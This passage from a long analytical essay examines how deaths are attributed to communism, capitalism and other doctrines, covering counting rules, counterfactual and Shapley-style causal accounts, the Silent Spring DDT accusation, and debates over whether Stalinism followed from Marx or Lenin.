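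The result still holds when China's official figures are adjusted for unregistered deaths. The demographer Judith Banister, who made that adjustment, put China's death rate in 1984 at 8 per 1,000. At that rate, the gap between India and China is 4 per 1,000, and India's extra deaths come to about 3.1 million a year, which reach the famine's death toll in nine and a half years.

Drèze and Sen still blamed the famine mainly on the policies of Mao's government and its delay in correcting them. They argued that a free press and an opposition would have forced the government to act. India had both, and it had avoided large famines since independence despite several bad harvests. But newspapers report famine far more readily than ordinary hunger, and India did much less than China to provide rural clinics and cheap food. The foreword to a research paper by Sen calls it a paradox that China had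 conquered everyday hunger but not famine, while India had done the reverse.

In early 2000, when American newspapers were reviewing the English translation of the *Black Book*, the linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky applied its admirers' reasoning to democratic capitalism. He agreed that the Chinese famine should be attributed to communism. But he argued that if a political system is to blame for people who starve because it lacks a free press, a system is also to blame for people who die because it lacks public health care. By that method, India's "democratic capitalist experiment" had caused more than 100 million deaths by 1979, more than communism had caused worldwide since 1917. He added that this conclusion followed from the principles of the *Black Book* and its reviewers and was not his own judgement.

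Chomsky did not give enough support for his figure of 100 million. Drèze and Sen calculated 3.9 million extra deaths for 1986 alone and did not total earlier years. India's population averaged roughly 500 million between 1947 and 1979, so 100 million extra deaths would require its death rate to exceed China's by an average of about 6 per 1,000 people a year. That is more than the gap in 1986, although the two countries had started with similar death rates. The gap may have been wider in the 1960s and 1970s, but Chomsky gave no yearly figures.

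Chomsky also changed the method. The *Black Book* doesn't count deaths from ordinary poverty against communist governments, and the same rule would exclude such deaths in India. His total depends on using China's death rate as the standard. If India's higher rate counts against democratic capitalism, China's lower rate must count in favour of communism, and by that measure Mao's government saved far more people than the famine killed. Still, Chomsky was right that counting only spectacular disasters favours any system whose victims die a few at a time.

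Others reject the comparison altogether. The Marxist economist Utsa Patnaik (2011) dismisses the estimate of 27 to 30 million famine deaths as part of a campaign to vilify Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2010), attacks the comparison from the opposite side. He argues that letting strangers die of poverty is not morally equivalent to murder, that China must also have had many deaths from malnutrition outside the famine years, and that India was "an explicitly socialist country" at the time.

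Caplan's first reply is a serious one. The Chinese state took 28 per cent of the grain harvest in 1959, up from 17 per cent in 1957, and exported more grain than it imported while villagers starved. Taking someone's food is different from failing to build them a clinic. But if deaths from neglect don't count against India, they don't count against communist governments either, and many deaths from illness and poverty in those countries drop out of their totals. His second reply would reduce the gap without closing it, unless the evidence on life expectancy is also badly wrong.

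### "Not real communism" and "not real capitalism"

Caplan's third reply is a version of a common defence. People sympathetic to communism often say that the Soviet Union was not real communism because the workers never controlled the factories, and people sympathetic to capitalism say that British India was not real capitalism because a foreign government ruled it by force.

This defence is relevant if the charge is against a doctrine, but not if it is against regimes. When we judge a doctrine by what a government did, it matters whether the government followed it. A dictator who calls his country a democratic republic, for example, tells us little about democracy. Courtois anticipated the defence, writing that his subject was "flesh-and-blood Communism" and not the ideal societies of Plato or Thomas More. He also pointed out that the Bolsheviks chose to rename their party "Communist" and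 put up a monument to More.

The defence is unfair when people use it only for failures. If Peter says the Soviet Union wasn't communist, he can't credit communism with Soviet schools and hospitals or the victory over Hitler. If Ruth says India wasn't capitalist because its government planned the economy, she can't count South Korea as one of capitalism's great successes, as many people do. Drèze and Sen describe heavy state planning in South Korea too, and call its record far from laissez-faire.

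A good way to avoid this is to settle which governments belong to an ideology before looking at what happened under them. Two simple tests are what a government calls itself and how its economy works, but neither always gives a clear answer. The Indian state of Kerala has achievements in health comparable to China's, according to Drèze and Sen. Its voters first elected a communist government in 1957, but it has always been part of a democracy with private property. Defenders of communism and of capitalism could both claim it, and a rule that is fair to both has to classify Kerala before anyone knows whether the result will be flattering.

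### Lives saved

People often give their own side generous credit. Defenders of capitalism point with reason to the growth that followed China's market reforms of 1979. Drèze and Sen report that farm output doubled by 1986, and that the number of rural Chinese below the poverty line fell from 200 million to 70 million. But the death rate stopped falling after decades of decline. Banister estimated that deaths among baby girls rose from about 38 per 1,000 births in 1978 to 67 in 1984, while deaths among baby boys fell slightly.

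Drèze and Sen suggest several explanations for the rise in China's official death rate. The share of rural production brigades that offered cooperative health insurance fell from 90 per cent in 1977 to about 34 per cent in 1985, as the reforms broke up the communes that had paid for it. The government also introduced its one-child policy in 1979, and some parents who wanted a son killed or neglected their daughters. Better registration may account for part of the rise. The loss of insurance is plausibly linked to the market reforms, but the one-child policy was a communist party's decision, and no theory of free markets recommends it. Someone who credits capitalism with the higher incomes should at least ask whether it is also responsible for the deaths that followed the loss of insurance.

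Credit for public health is no easier to assign to an ideology than blame for deaths. Drèze and Sen give Chile, China, Costa Rica, Cuba and Jamaica as examples of countries that cut child deaths through public services without waiting for fast economic growth. These countries shared that policy, but between 1960 and 1985 they included communist states, democracies and, for part of that time, a right-wing military dictatorship.

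Even when a system is rightly credited with saving lives, those lives shouldn't simply be subtracted from the deaths charged to it. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients may not murder one, and the government that built village clinics was no more entitled to beat peasants to death. Subtraction makes sense when asking whether people lived longer under a system than they otherwise would have, but lives saved elsewhere are hardly relevant to what its rulers did wrong. Reporting lives saved and deaths separately lets readers consider both questions.

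### Totals and rates

Death totals make governments look less deadly if they ruled small countries or fell quickly. In Courtois's count, Cambodia accounts for only 2 per cent of the deaths, but the 2 million who died there were about a quarter of the population. If the Chinese famine killed 30 million people, its toll was fifteen times as high, but less than 5 per cent of China's population. The 3,000 deaths in Czechoslovakia were about 0.02 per cent of its population. Both Cambodia and Czechoslovakia had communist governments, but the share of the population that died was more than a thousand times higher in Cambodia. This supports Margolin's objection to a single total, because an average across countries that differ this much does not describe any of them.

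On Courtois's figures, communism killed more people than Nazism in total but fewer per year. His 94 million deaths under communism over eighty years come to about 1.2 million a year, and his 25 million under the Nazis over twelve years come to about 2.1 million a year. The Nazis also ruled far fewer people than the communists, who at their height governed about a third of humanity.

Death rates can also mislead, because they don't show how many people died. A massacre that kills all 200 people in a village has a death rate of 100 per cent, but nobody would call it a worse disaster than the Chinese famine. A comparison of systems needs both the total and the rate.

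### One strict and one broad rule

The table applies two rules to the Soviet Union and to British India. The strict rule counts only people killed on purpose by officials, police or soldiers. The broad rule adds deaths in camps and during deportations, and deaths from hunger and disease above a recent normal rate. Neither rule counts people killed by a foreign army.

| | Soviet Union, 1921–1953 | British India, 1891–1920 |
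|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | about 800,000 recorded executions | at least 379, the official count for the Amritsar massacre of 1919 |
| Broad rule | about 14 million | about 50 million |
| Broad rule, per 1,000 people a year | about 2.6 | about 5.7 |

The Soviet figure of 14 million consists of the 3.3 million deaths recorded in the archives, 5.5 million for the famine of 1932–33 and 5 million for the famine of 1921. The Indian figure is Sullivan and Hickel's total calculated with India's own death rate in the 1880s as the baseline.

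The Soviet Union has by far the higher total under the strict rule, and British India does under the broad one. Removing the 20 million influenza deaths that Mike Davis estimated would leave India with 30 million, still twice the Soviet total. Mixing the rules widens the gap in either direction. Applying the broad rule to the Soviet Union and the strict rule to India gives 14 million against a few hundred, while the reverse gives 800,000 against 50 million.

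The figures within each row are not perfectly comparable either. The Soviet police kept registers of executions, whereas 379 is the official count for one afternoon at Amritsar and excludes people British troops killed elsewhere in those thirty years. The broad Soviet total adds up deaths from known disasters, while the Indian one covers every year. The Soviet total therefore leaves out deaths that the Indian method would count, such as those from hunger behind the front in the Second World War.

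### Doctrines that openly call for violence

Some critics think that even a uniform rule can be unfair. Paczkowski asked whether the same standard can apply to an ideology that "openly planned genocide" and to one that promised equality and social justice. A Nazi who murdered Jews was carrying out his leaders' programme, whereas a communist official who let a village starve was breaking a promise to feed it. Margolin said that communist leaders such as Khrushchev had questioned their side's mass crimes, but that he had yet to hear a Nazi do so.

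This argument helps communism in a comparison with Nazism but hurts it in one with liberal capitalism. Marx and Engels called for the forcible overthrow of the existing order in the *Communist Manifesto*, and Malia maintained that Lenin expected and wanted a civil war to crush "class enemies". No classic defence of free trade calls for war on a class. A liberal could therefore use Paczkowski's question to argue for judging capitalism by a lighter standard.

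One reply is that a call for violence is evidence about causes and blame, and should not affect the count of deaths. If soldiers take a village's grain and a thousand people starve, the death toll is a thousand whatever the government's founders wrote. The founders' words may help explain why the soldiers came and how guilty their commanders were. But using those words both to decide which deaths to include and to assign blame counts the same evidence twice.

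A lighter standard for doctrines with kind aims would also reward hypocrisy. Colonial governments described conquest as a civilising mission. If stated aims reduced the number of deaths attributed to an ideology, an empire that starved people while promising them progress would get a lower count than one that starved them and admitted it. People would also disagree about which texts to read, because some socialist parties that drew on Marx sought power only through elections.

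The objection is still right that a death toll depends on opportunity as well as aims. The political scientist Vladimir Tismăneanu pointed out that nobody knows how many people the Nazis would have killed if Hitler had won the war, and that the victims would probably have included millions more Slavs. A party that wants to exterminate a people may kill no one because it never gains power, but that doesn't make its programme less dangerous.

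## What it means for an idea to cause deaths

A founder's words can help explain why soldiers came to take the grain only if those words made a difference to what the soldiers did. Philosophers, lawyers and historians have several accounts of what it takes for one particular event to cause another, which they developed around events such as gunshots, fires and battles. These accounts are harder to apply to ideas, because an idea has no single date or place and affects the world only through people who act on it.

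### The but-for test

Under the simplest account, the but-for test, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a full theory in 1973. He compared the actual world with other possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). The claim "Without the commander's order, the prisoners would have lived" is true if some world with no order and living prisoners is more like ours than any world with no order and dead prisoners. The most similar world without the order has the same history as ours until just before the order, when a small "miracle" stops the commander from giving it. Events then follow the ordinary laws of nature.

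The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. The dictator would have died without her shot, yet she obviously killed him. Lewis solved this by counting an event as a cause if it starts a chain in which each event depends on the one before. Here, the death depends on the bullet in mid-air, because by then the second assassin has stood down, and the bullet depends on the first assassin taking aim.

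When an idea leads to killing, another idea could often have taken its place. A ruler who shoots prisoners because he believes in class war might, without that belief, have adopted a doctrine of racial purity and shot the same people. In that case, the doctrine of class war caused the killings, but its absence would have saved nobody. People who ask how many deaths an ideology caused often want to know how many people would have lived without it, but the two numbers can differ.

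Lewis also allowed for chance. If someone turns a dial that makes a bomb much more likely to explode, and it explodes, they caused the explosion even though it might have happened anyway. This version of his account suits doctrines better, since few historians would say that any doctrine made a famine certain or that the famine could not have happened without it.

### Three ways to remove an idea

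To apply the but-for test to communism and the Great Leap famine, Ruth has to imagine China without communism, which she can do in at least three ways.

She can imagine that Marx never wrote. Other socialists had called for common ownership before him, so a similar movement might have arisen, but more than a century of history would have gone differently, and nobody can estimate China's death rate in 1960 in such a world. Or she can imagine that Marx wrote but nobody in China believed him. Then the Communist Party would not have won the civil war in 1949, and the answer depends on who would have governed instead. Or she can imagine that the party took power but never forced farmers into communes in 1958. She has much better evidence for this case, because the same party governed the same country in 1957 without a famine on that scale. But communists still govern China in this case, so the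 comparison could show that the policy caused the famine, and she would still have to connect the policy to the doctrine.

The sociologist Max Weber wrote in 1905 that a historian tests a cause by removing it in thought and asking whether the outcome would have changed. Reiss (2009) points out in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* that Weber didn't explain how to remove it. Reiss studied how historians do this in practice and found that they ask how the change could have come about, rather than using Lewis's miracles.

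One of his examples is Yuen Foong Khong's study of whether Britain could have stood up to Hitler in 1938. Khong asked who else could plausibly have been prime minister, rather than imagining that Neville Chamberlain had suddenly become a hawk. He found three politicians known to favour a harder line. In another example, two scholars of the Cuban missile crisis considered how the Soviet Union would have responded if the United States had attacked the missile sites. They concluded that it depended on the attack. An air strike that killed several hundred Soviet soldiers might have led to a different response from an invasion that caused tens of thousands of Soviet casualties and overthrew Castro.

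The historians' method works better for ideas than imagining a miracle does. A miracle that wiped communism from every mind in China in 1958 would leave a ruling party with millions of members and no creed, and nobody knows what such a party would do. If Ruth asks how China could have come to lack communism, she has to say what people would have believed instead, which matters because the same grievances might have drawn them to another doctrine, better or worse. How well anyone can judge such alternatives is a separate problem.

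### Conditions, tendencies and interventions

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that what we call a cause is usually an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose that grain seizures, a drought and closed roads together guarantee a famine. The seizures are insufficient alone but a necessary part of the set, because the drought and closed roads would not have been enough without them. The set is sufficient but unnecessary, because a siege can also starve a city. The seizures are therefore an INUS condition of this famine, and so are the drought and the closed roads.

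Under this account, a doctrine can be a cause of a famine without being the only one. Ruth's collective farms and Peter's censored press can both qualify. But every necessary member of the set qualifies equally, including the weather, so the account gives no way to tell which cause mattered most.

Weber wanted to separate causes that tend to produce a kind of harm from causes that produced it by chance. He borrowed the distinction from the physiologist Johannes von Kries, who gave the example of a coachman who dozes off and takes the wrong road, where lightning kills his passenger. The passenger would have lived if the coachman had stayed awake, but dozing off doesn't generally make a lightning strike more likely. If the carriage had overturned instead, the nap would have been what Weber called an adequate cause, one that raises the probability of that kind of outcome.

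A doctrine passes Weber's test if putting it into practice tends to lead to mass death. If a man takes a cookbook for a coded message and murders his neighbour, the cookbook passes the but-for test, because he would not have killed without it, but it fails Weber's test, because cookbooks do not tend to lead to murder. Weber's test can draw on evidence from several countries, which is an advantage over a test applied to one famine. But if most communist governments were also dictatorships in poor countries fresh from civil war, a high death rate under them does not show which of these features tends to lead to mass death.

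Another approach defines causes by what would happen if someone intervened. A barometer's reading falls when air pressure falls, but pushing the needle down doesn't lower the air pressure. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that a good explanation rests on relationships that stay stable under interventions. An ideal intervention on a belief would change the belief and affect deaths only through it. Banning a pamphlet is a poor intervention because the police who confiscate it also frighten people. A hill that happens to block a radio station's signal from some villages comes much closer, because it changes what people hear and little else. A researcher could use it to measure the effect of the broadcasts, but not of the whole ideology behind them.

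### Degrees of responsibility

None of these accounts measures how much of a harm is due to each cause. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. It builds on a definition of cause by Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which an event can be a cause even if the outcome didn't depend on it, as long as the outcome would have depended on it if certain other things had been different.

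Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote made a difference, but if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that event. Here N is 5, so each of the eleven voters has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election no changes are needed, so each of the winner's six supporters has a responsibility of 1.

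As that example shows, the numbers aren't shares of a whole. Halpern gives another example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), where one person controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. The first person's responsibility is 1 and the second's is 1/2, for a total of 1.5.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility that a person should have expected to have, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A writer whose book led to a massacre a century later could have a high responsibility for it and almost no blame, if no reasonable person could have foreseen it. The measure leaves out the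 person's intentions and alternatives, and Chockler and Halpern say that a moral verdict requires both.

The results also depend on how the analyst describes the situation. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge in *Causes and Explanations* that two closely related models can disagree about whether one event caused another. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) makes the same point with a traffic accident, for which people can name different causes depending on the variables they choose. An analyst who includes "communist doctrine" as a variable but not "censorship" cannot find that censorship caused a famine.

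### A famine with two causes

An invented example shows why the share of deaths due to an idea has no single value. A government may or may not follow a doctrine about how to handle grain, and a drought may or may not occur. The table gives the number of deaths in each case.

| | No drought | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Without the doctrine | 0 | 200 |
| With the doctrine | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a government follows a doctrine, a drought comes, and 1,000 people die. Without the doctrine, 200 would have died, so 800 deaths depend on it. Without the drought, 100 would have died, so 900 deaths depend on it. Both calculations are correct, but they add up to 1,700 deaths when only 1,000 people died. The doctrine alone would have caused 100 deaths and the drought alone 200. The other 700 deaths required both, so the but-for test counts them twice.

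Someone who wants the shares to add up has to divide the 700. The best-known method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how partners could split the gains from a joint venture. It introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. The doctrine adds 100 deaths if it comes first and 800 if it comes after the drought, for an average of 450. The drought adds 200 if it comes first and 900 if it comes after the doctrine, for an average of 550.

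| Method | Doctrine | Drought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from each cause alone | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| But-for test | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Shapley division | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to deaths from each cause alone | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |

Shapley proved that his method of division is the only one that meets a few conditions that look reasonable. One condition is that causes with identical effects get identical shares, which here means splitting the 700 joint deaths equally. No fact about the famine makes half of each joint death belong to the doctrine, though an equal split may be a fair way to divide a bill. Dividing the deaths in proportion to what each cause does alone, as in the last row, also gives a total of 1,000 and cuts the doctrine's share by about a quarter.

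The Shapley division also depends on how the causes are listed. Suppose the drought consisted of two failed rains, one in spring and one in autumn, and either failure alone would have been harmless. There are now three causes and six possible orders. The doctrine adds 800 deaths in the two orders where it comes last and 100 in the other four, so its average falls from 450 to 333, although nothing about the famine has changed. Now suppose the drought counts as one cause and the doctrine as two, say a rule that farmers must hand over grain and a rule that they can't leave their villages. If neither rule has any effect without the other, the two together get 567. Critics and defenders of the doctrine can therefore change its share by choosing which causes to split.

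The problem remains with Chockler and Halpern's measure, because its result depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is that more than 500 people died, the doctrine and the drought each have a responsibility of 1. If the outcome is that at least 150 people died, the drought's responsibility is still 1 but the doctrine's is 0, since the drought alone would have killed 200 people and the doctrine alone only 100.

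The numbers in the first table don't depend on any of these choices, so in this example it is true that, given the drought, 800 fewer people would have died without the doctrine. The claim that the doctrine was responsible for 45 per cent of the deaths is true only under one convention, and a writer who uses such a percentage should name the convention. For a real famine, only the figure of 1,000 could come from records, and historians would have to estimate the other three.

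### When one thinker influences another

The doctrine in the table went straight into practice. Real doctrines pass through readers first, and tracing that step is difficult too. The historian Quentin Skinner examined it in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). To say with confidence that one writer influenced another, he argued, a historian should be able to show that:

- the later writer knew the earlier one's work
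- the later writer could not have found the ideas anywhere else
- the later writer could not have arrived at them independently

Suppose a finance minister refuses to import grain during a famine, and historians later find a pamphlet against interfering with trade among his papers. Notes in his handwriting in the margin would meet the first condition. The second would fail if a dozen newspapers were making the same argument that year, and the third would fail if he was a merchant's son who had disliked customs officers since childhood.

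The last two conditions amount to a but-for test and share its weakness. If the minister took his view from the pamphlet, the pamphlet influenced him, even if he would otherwise have taken the same view from a newspaper the next day. The conditions work better as a standard of proof than as a definition, though they are a very demanding standard, as Skinner admitted about the last one. In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the search for influences, Hyrkkänen (1983) went further and concluded that proving intellectual influence is practically impossible.

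That conclusion seems too strong for cases where a person wrote down what changed their mind. But claims of influence often rest only on resemblance and dates, which are weak evidence. Skinner also warned against treating ideas as fixed units that pass from book to book. A ruler who quotes a philosopher may mean something the philosopher would not have recognised, and then we can learn little about the ruler's policy from the philosopher's book.

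### Choices that come between an idea and a harm

A reader still has to act on an idea, and the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that the reader's act often breaks the causal link. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they argued that courts rely on the same distinctions people use in ordinary causal judgements. A fire needs a dropped match, oxygen and something to burn, but people call only the match the cause. Similarly, if one person leaves a gate open and another walks in and commits a murder, people say that the murderer caused the death. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* summarises the rule that only a "free, voluntary and informed act" by another person breaks the chain.

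Applied strictly, the rule would clear nearly everyone who wrote down a doctrine, whether a racist tract or an economic theory, because someone else always chose to carry it out. But the rule doesn't cover a conscript who shoots because his officer will otherwise shoot him, since he isn't acting freely. Nor does it cover people who act on false information, since they aren't making an informed choice. In 1958 Chinese officials told farmers to plant seedlings very close together because a mistaken theory promised bigger harvests. The officials chose the planting but not the crop failure, so their choice doesn't rule out the theory as a cause. Hart and Honoré also treated persuading or ordering someone to do harm as a separate kind of link, which can make a person responsible even when the other person acts freely.

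The rule is more useful for assigning responsibility than for working out what difference an idea made. Each reader of a pamphlet that calls for a pogrom is free to ignore it, but if a million people read it, some may well act on it and kill people who would otherwise have lived. Someone trying to prevent another pogrom needs to know about this effect, regardless of who is to blame.

### Did *Silent Spring* kill millions of people?

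In 1962, the American science writer Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a book about the dangers of overusing pesticides. Her critics say that it led to a ban on the insecticide DDT, which kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and that millions of people died as a result. The Christian Science Monitor's *Smearing Rachel Carson* reported that some hold her responsible for more deaths than Hitler.

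The claim that Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* caused malaria deaths depends on a chain of events: the book led to a ban, the ban stopped governments from using DDT against malaria, and people died whom DDT would have saved. It is better to check first whether these events happened. One could also defend Carson with Hart and Honoré's rule, because donors and health officials made free choices along the way, but anyone who accepts that defence has to offer the same one to Marx for what Stalin did.

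There has never been a worldwide ban on using DDT against malaria. The United States banned DDT in farming in 1972, with an exception for public health emergencies. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, an international treaty, allowed DDT for disease control but prohibited other uses, and called for an eventual phase-out. At least 11 countries were using DDT against malaria when John Quiggin and Tim Lambert wrote about it in the magazine Prospect in 2008.

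The dates don't fit the claim either. The World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, mainly by spraying DDT on the inside walls of houses. It never extended the campaign to sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst. Sri Lanka had cut its cases from millions to 29 by 1964 and stopped spraying, but in 1968–69 it had half a million cases. It went back to DDT, but farmers had used so much of it that mosquitoes had become resistant, and in the mid-1970s the country had to switch to another insecticide. The WHO's governing assembly gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969, three years before the American ban.

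Carson had warned that overuse would breed resistant mosquitoes. If her book reduced crop spraying, it may have kept DDT effective for longer in some places and saved lives. Nobody has shown how large that effect was, so it is uncertain whether the book increased or reduced malaria deaths overall.

A weaker version of the accusation, that DDT's bad reputation may have cost some lives, is harder to dismiss. Quiggin and Lambert quote a WHO official, Allan Schapira, who said that donors sometimes insisted on another insecticide even when a government wanted DDT and the evidence showed that it was the best option. The campaigner Roger Bate replied in Prospect's *DDT works* (2008) that the number of people who died for lack of DDT was impossible to know but "must be millions". *Rachel Carson’s legacy nothing to celebrate*, published a year earlier by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market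 think tank, also blamed the conditions attached to Western aid, but suggested several hundred thousand deaths. Estimates that far apart look like guesses. Salon (2007) reported that few African countries had relied on DDT in the previous quarter of a century, which limits how many deaths its absence there could explain.

Even if donor pressure killed many people, *Silent Spring* is only one possible source of that pressure. Bate himself wrote that Carson was "certainly not to blame" for the campaign against DDT after her death in 1964. Quiggin and Lambert attribute DDT's bad reputation to its massive misuse in the 1960s and 1970s, which would have happened without her. They also trace the popularity of the accusation against her to a lobby group that the tobacco company Philip Morris secretly funded. That may explain why so many people heard the accusation, but it isn't evidence about malaria.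 The evidence on bans, dates and resistance is enough to reject the claim that the book caused millions of deaths by getting DDT banned, but it doesn't rule out that hostility to DDT, which the book encouraged, caused some deaths.

### Why people call rule-breakers "the cause"

Events have many causes, but people usually name only one. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought they had no right to single one out, because the real cause is the whole set of conditions. Experiments show that which cause people choose depends partly on what they regard as normal or right.

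Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe describe several of these experiments in *Cause and Norm* (2009). In one, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Both people did the same thing, and the problem depended equally on both. But on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), participants gave an average of 5.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant.

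One explanation is that people wanted to blame the professor and chose their words accordingly. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories in which there was nothing to blame anyone for. In one, a patient gets a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign a form. The doctor signs in breach of hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Participants agreed more that the doctor caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist did (2.5). In another story, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery, only one of which is supposed to be there. Participants agreed more that the misplaced wire caused the short circuit (4.9) than that the other wire did (2.7). The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

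Hitchcock and Knobe concluded that when something abnormal happens, people imagine the normal alternative and call whatever departed from it the cause. They think this habit is useful because it is usually better to stop the professor from taking pens than to stop the assistant.

In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) gave participants a story in which coloured powder at a music festival catches fire from a man's cigarette and injures several people. Participants rated the man as more of a cause if he had also ignored a request to wear a green cap, which had nothing to do with the fire. When other participants read both versions side by side, the difference disappeared, and more than 80 per cent rated his causal role the same in both. Güver and Kneer take this as evidence that people exaggerate the causal role of someone they want to blame. Samland and Waldmann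 offer another explanation, which is that the question "Did he cause it?" is ambiguous and some people take it to mean "Is he accountable for it?"

The stories are about pens and powder, so the effects may not be the same size for famines. But people disagree far more about what is normal in politics than about who may take a pen. Suppose a government abolished private farming and then left its granaries shut during a famine. Someone who regards private farming as normal may call its abolition "the cause", while someone who thinks every government owes its people food may say the cause was the shut granaries, even if they agree about every death and every counterfactual. A language model trained on their writing could learn either way of choosing a cause.

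A more neutral answer would call the policy "a cause" and name the others, or say roughly how many people would have lived without it. Güver and Kneer's second experiment also suggests comparing claims side by side. A writer who says that communism "caused" one famine and that another "occurred under" colonial rule can check whether the evidence justifies the different verbs. This won't remove every influence of values. When the festival had banned smoking, a rule that was relevant to the fire, participants still rated the man who broke it as more of a cause in the side-by-side comparison.

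Neutral wording can include causal verbs. It is more accurate to write that the Soviet state executed nearly 682,000 people in 1937 and 1938 than to write that they "lost their lives."

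## How historians and economists link a doctrine to mass killing and famine

Historians use four main kinds of evidence to judge whether a doctrine helped to cause a massacre or a famine:

- what the doctrine's texts tell followers to do
- whether the people who gave the orders knew those texts and acted on them
- whether believers in other places or periods behaved differently
- how well rival explanations, such as war, a weak state, one ruler's character or older hatreds, account for the same deaths

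A doctrine's texts are the easiest evidence to find but the weakest. A long book usually contains passages that support opposite policies, and most written calls for violence lead to none. Letters, minutes and diaries are more useful, particularly if the writers expected them to stay secret, because a leader who quotes Marx in a speech may only be justifying what he already wanted to do. Comparing believers in different countries helps to separate the doctrine's effects from those of local circumstances. Evidence for a rival explanation, such as war, does not by itself rule out ideology, because both can be causes of the same genocide.

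### Did Stalinism follow from Marxism or Leninism?

Stalin's government forced peasants onto collective farms, took their grain during a famine and shot hundreds of thousands of people. Historians have argued for decades about whether this followed from Marx's ideas, from Lenin's version of them or from neither.

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, a former communist, traced Stalinism back to Marx in a 1977 essay, *Marxist Roots of Stalinism*. In his account, Marx wanted a society in which private interests no longer clash with the common interest, and expected the abolition of private property to bring this about. Kołakowski argued that people's interests still clash without private property, so a government that insists on unity has to suppress these conflicts by force. He concluded that trying to carry out Marx's programme was likely to end in despotism, although Marx didn't intend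 this. He didn't claim that Stalin's reading of Marx was the only possible one.

Martin Malia, who wrote the foreword to the American *Black Book*, gave a more historical version of the argument in *The Soviet Tragedy* (1994). He defined socialism as the abolition of private property, profit and the market, and argued that only a party with total power could abolish all three. Lenin built such a party but retreated in 1921, when his New Economic Policy let peasants trade their grain again. In Malia's view, Stalin completed the programme by collectivising farming.

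The American historian Stephen Cohen argued the opposite in *Bolshevism and Stalinism*, which appeared in the same volume as Kołakowski's essay. In his account, Lenin's government was already a dictatorship, but Stalin's waged something close to a civil war against the peasants and then killed much of its own party. Before 1929 the Bolsheviks had disagreed about policy, and one of their leading theorists, Nikolai Bukharin, wanted to keep the grain market and win peasants over to cooperatives slowly. Bukharin was as much a Leninist as Stalin was. Cohen concluded that the doctrine allowed at least two very different policies, so it can't by itself explain why the party adopted the murderous one.

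Cohen's opponents can quote the *Communist Manifesto* on private land, but Cohen's side can cite Engels, who wrote in 1894 that socialists in power would persuade small peasants by example and not take their farms by force.

The Soviet archives support Kołakowski and Malia on one point, that the ideology was probably not just a cover for other motives. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, has remarked that Bolshevik leaders talked about class enemies behind closed doors much as they did in public. In May 1933, at the height of the famine, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were sabotaging his policy and fighting a "silent war" against the Soviet state.

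The record of other Marxists suggests that Lenin's ideas contributed more to mass killing and famine than Marx's did. Karl Kautsky, the best-known Marxist theorist of his day, condemned the Bolshevik dictatorship in 1918, and his fellow Social Democrats in Germany competed in elections and gave up office when they lost. Parties that followed Lenin set up one-party states almost everywhere they took power, but not all of them caused famines. Poland's communists abandoned forced collectivisation in 1956, and most of the country's farmland stayed in private hands.

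The best rival explanation is Stalin himself. After he died in 1953, the same party governed with the same doctrine, and political executions fell from hundreds of thousands to very few. His terror also struck committed communists. According to his successor Nikita Khrushchev, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. But Stalin could do this only because no court, parliament or newspaper could stop him, and Lenin's party had removed those checks before he took over.

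Much of the dispute depends on whether the New Economic Policy could have lasted. Malia thought a communist party could not tolerate a market for long, whereas Cohen thought Bukharin's course was a real alternative. Otherwise the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Kołakowski's claim that Marx's programme makes despotism likely is compatible with Cohen's claim that Leninism didn't make Stalin's terror inevitable. The comparisons support a strong link between Leninism and one-party rule and a weaker one between Leninism and famine. They give the least support to blaming Marx for the executions of 1937–38.

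### Nazi ideology and the Holocaust

The Nazis who murdered about six million Jews belonged to an antisemitic movement, but historians have disagreed about how its ideology led to the murders.

Intentionalists such as Lucy Dawidowicz, in *The War Against the Jews* (1975), argued that Hitler had wanted to destroy the Jews since early in his career, and did so once he had gained power and the war gave him the opportunity. In their view, the policies of the 1930s were steps towards that end.

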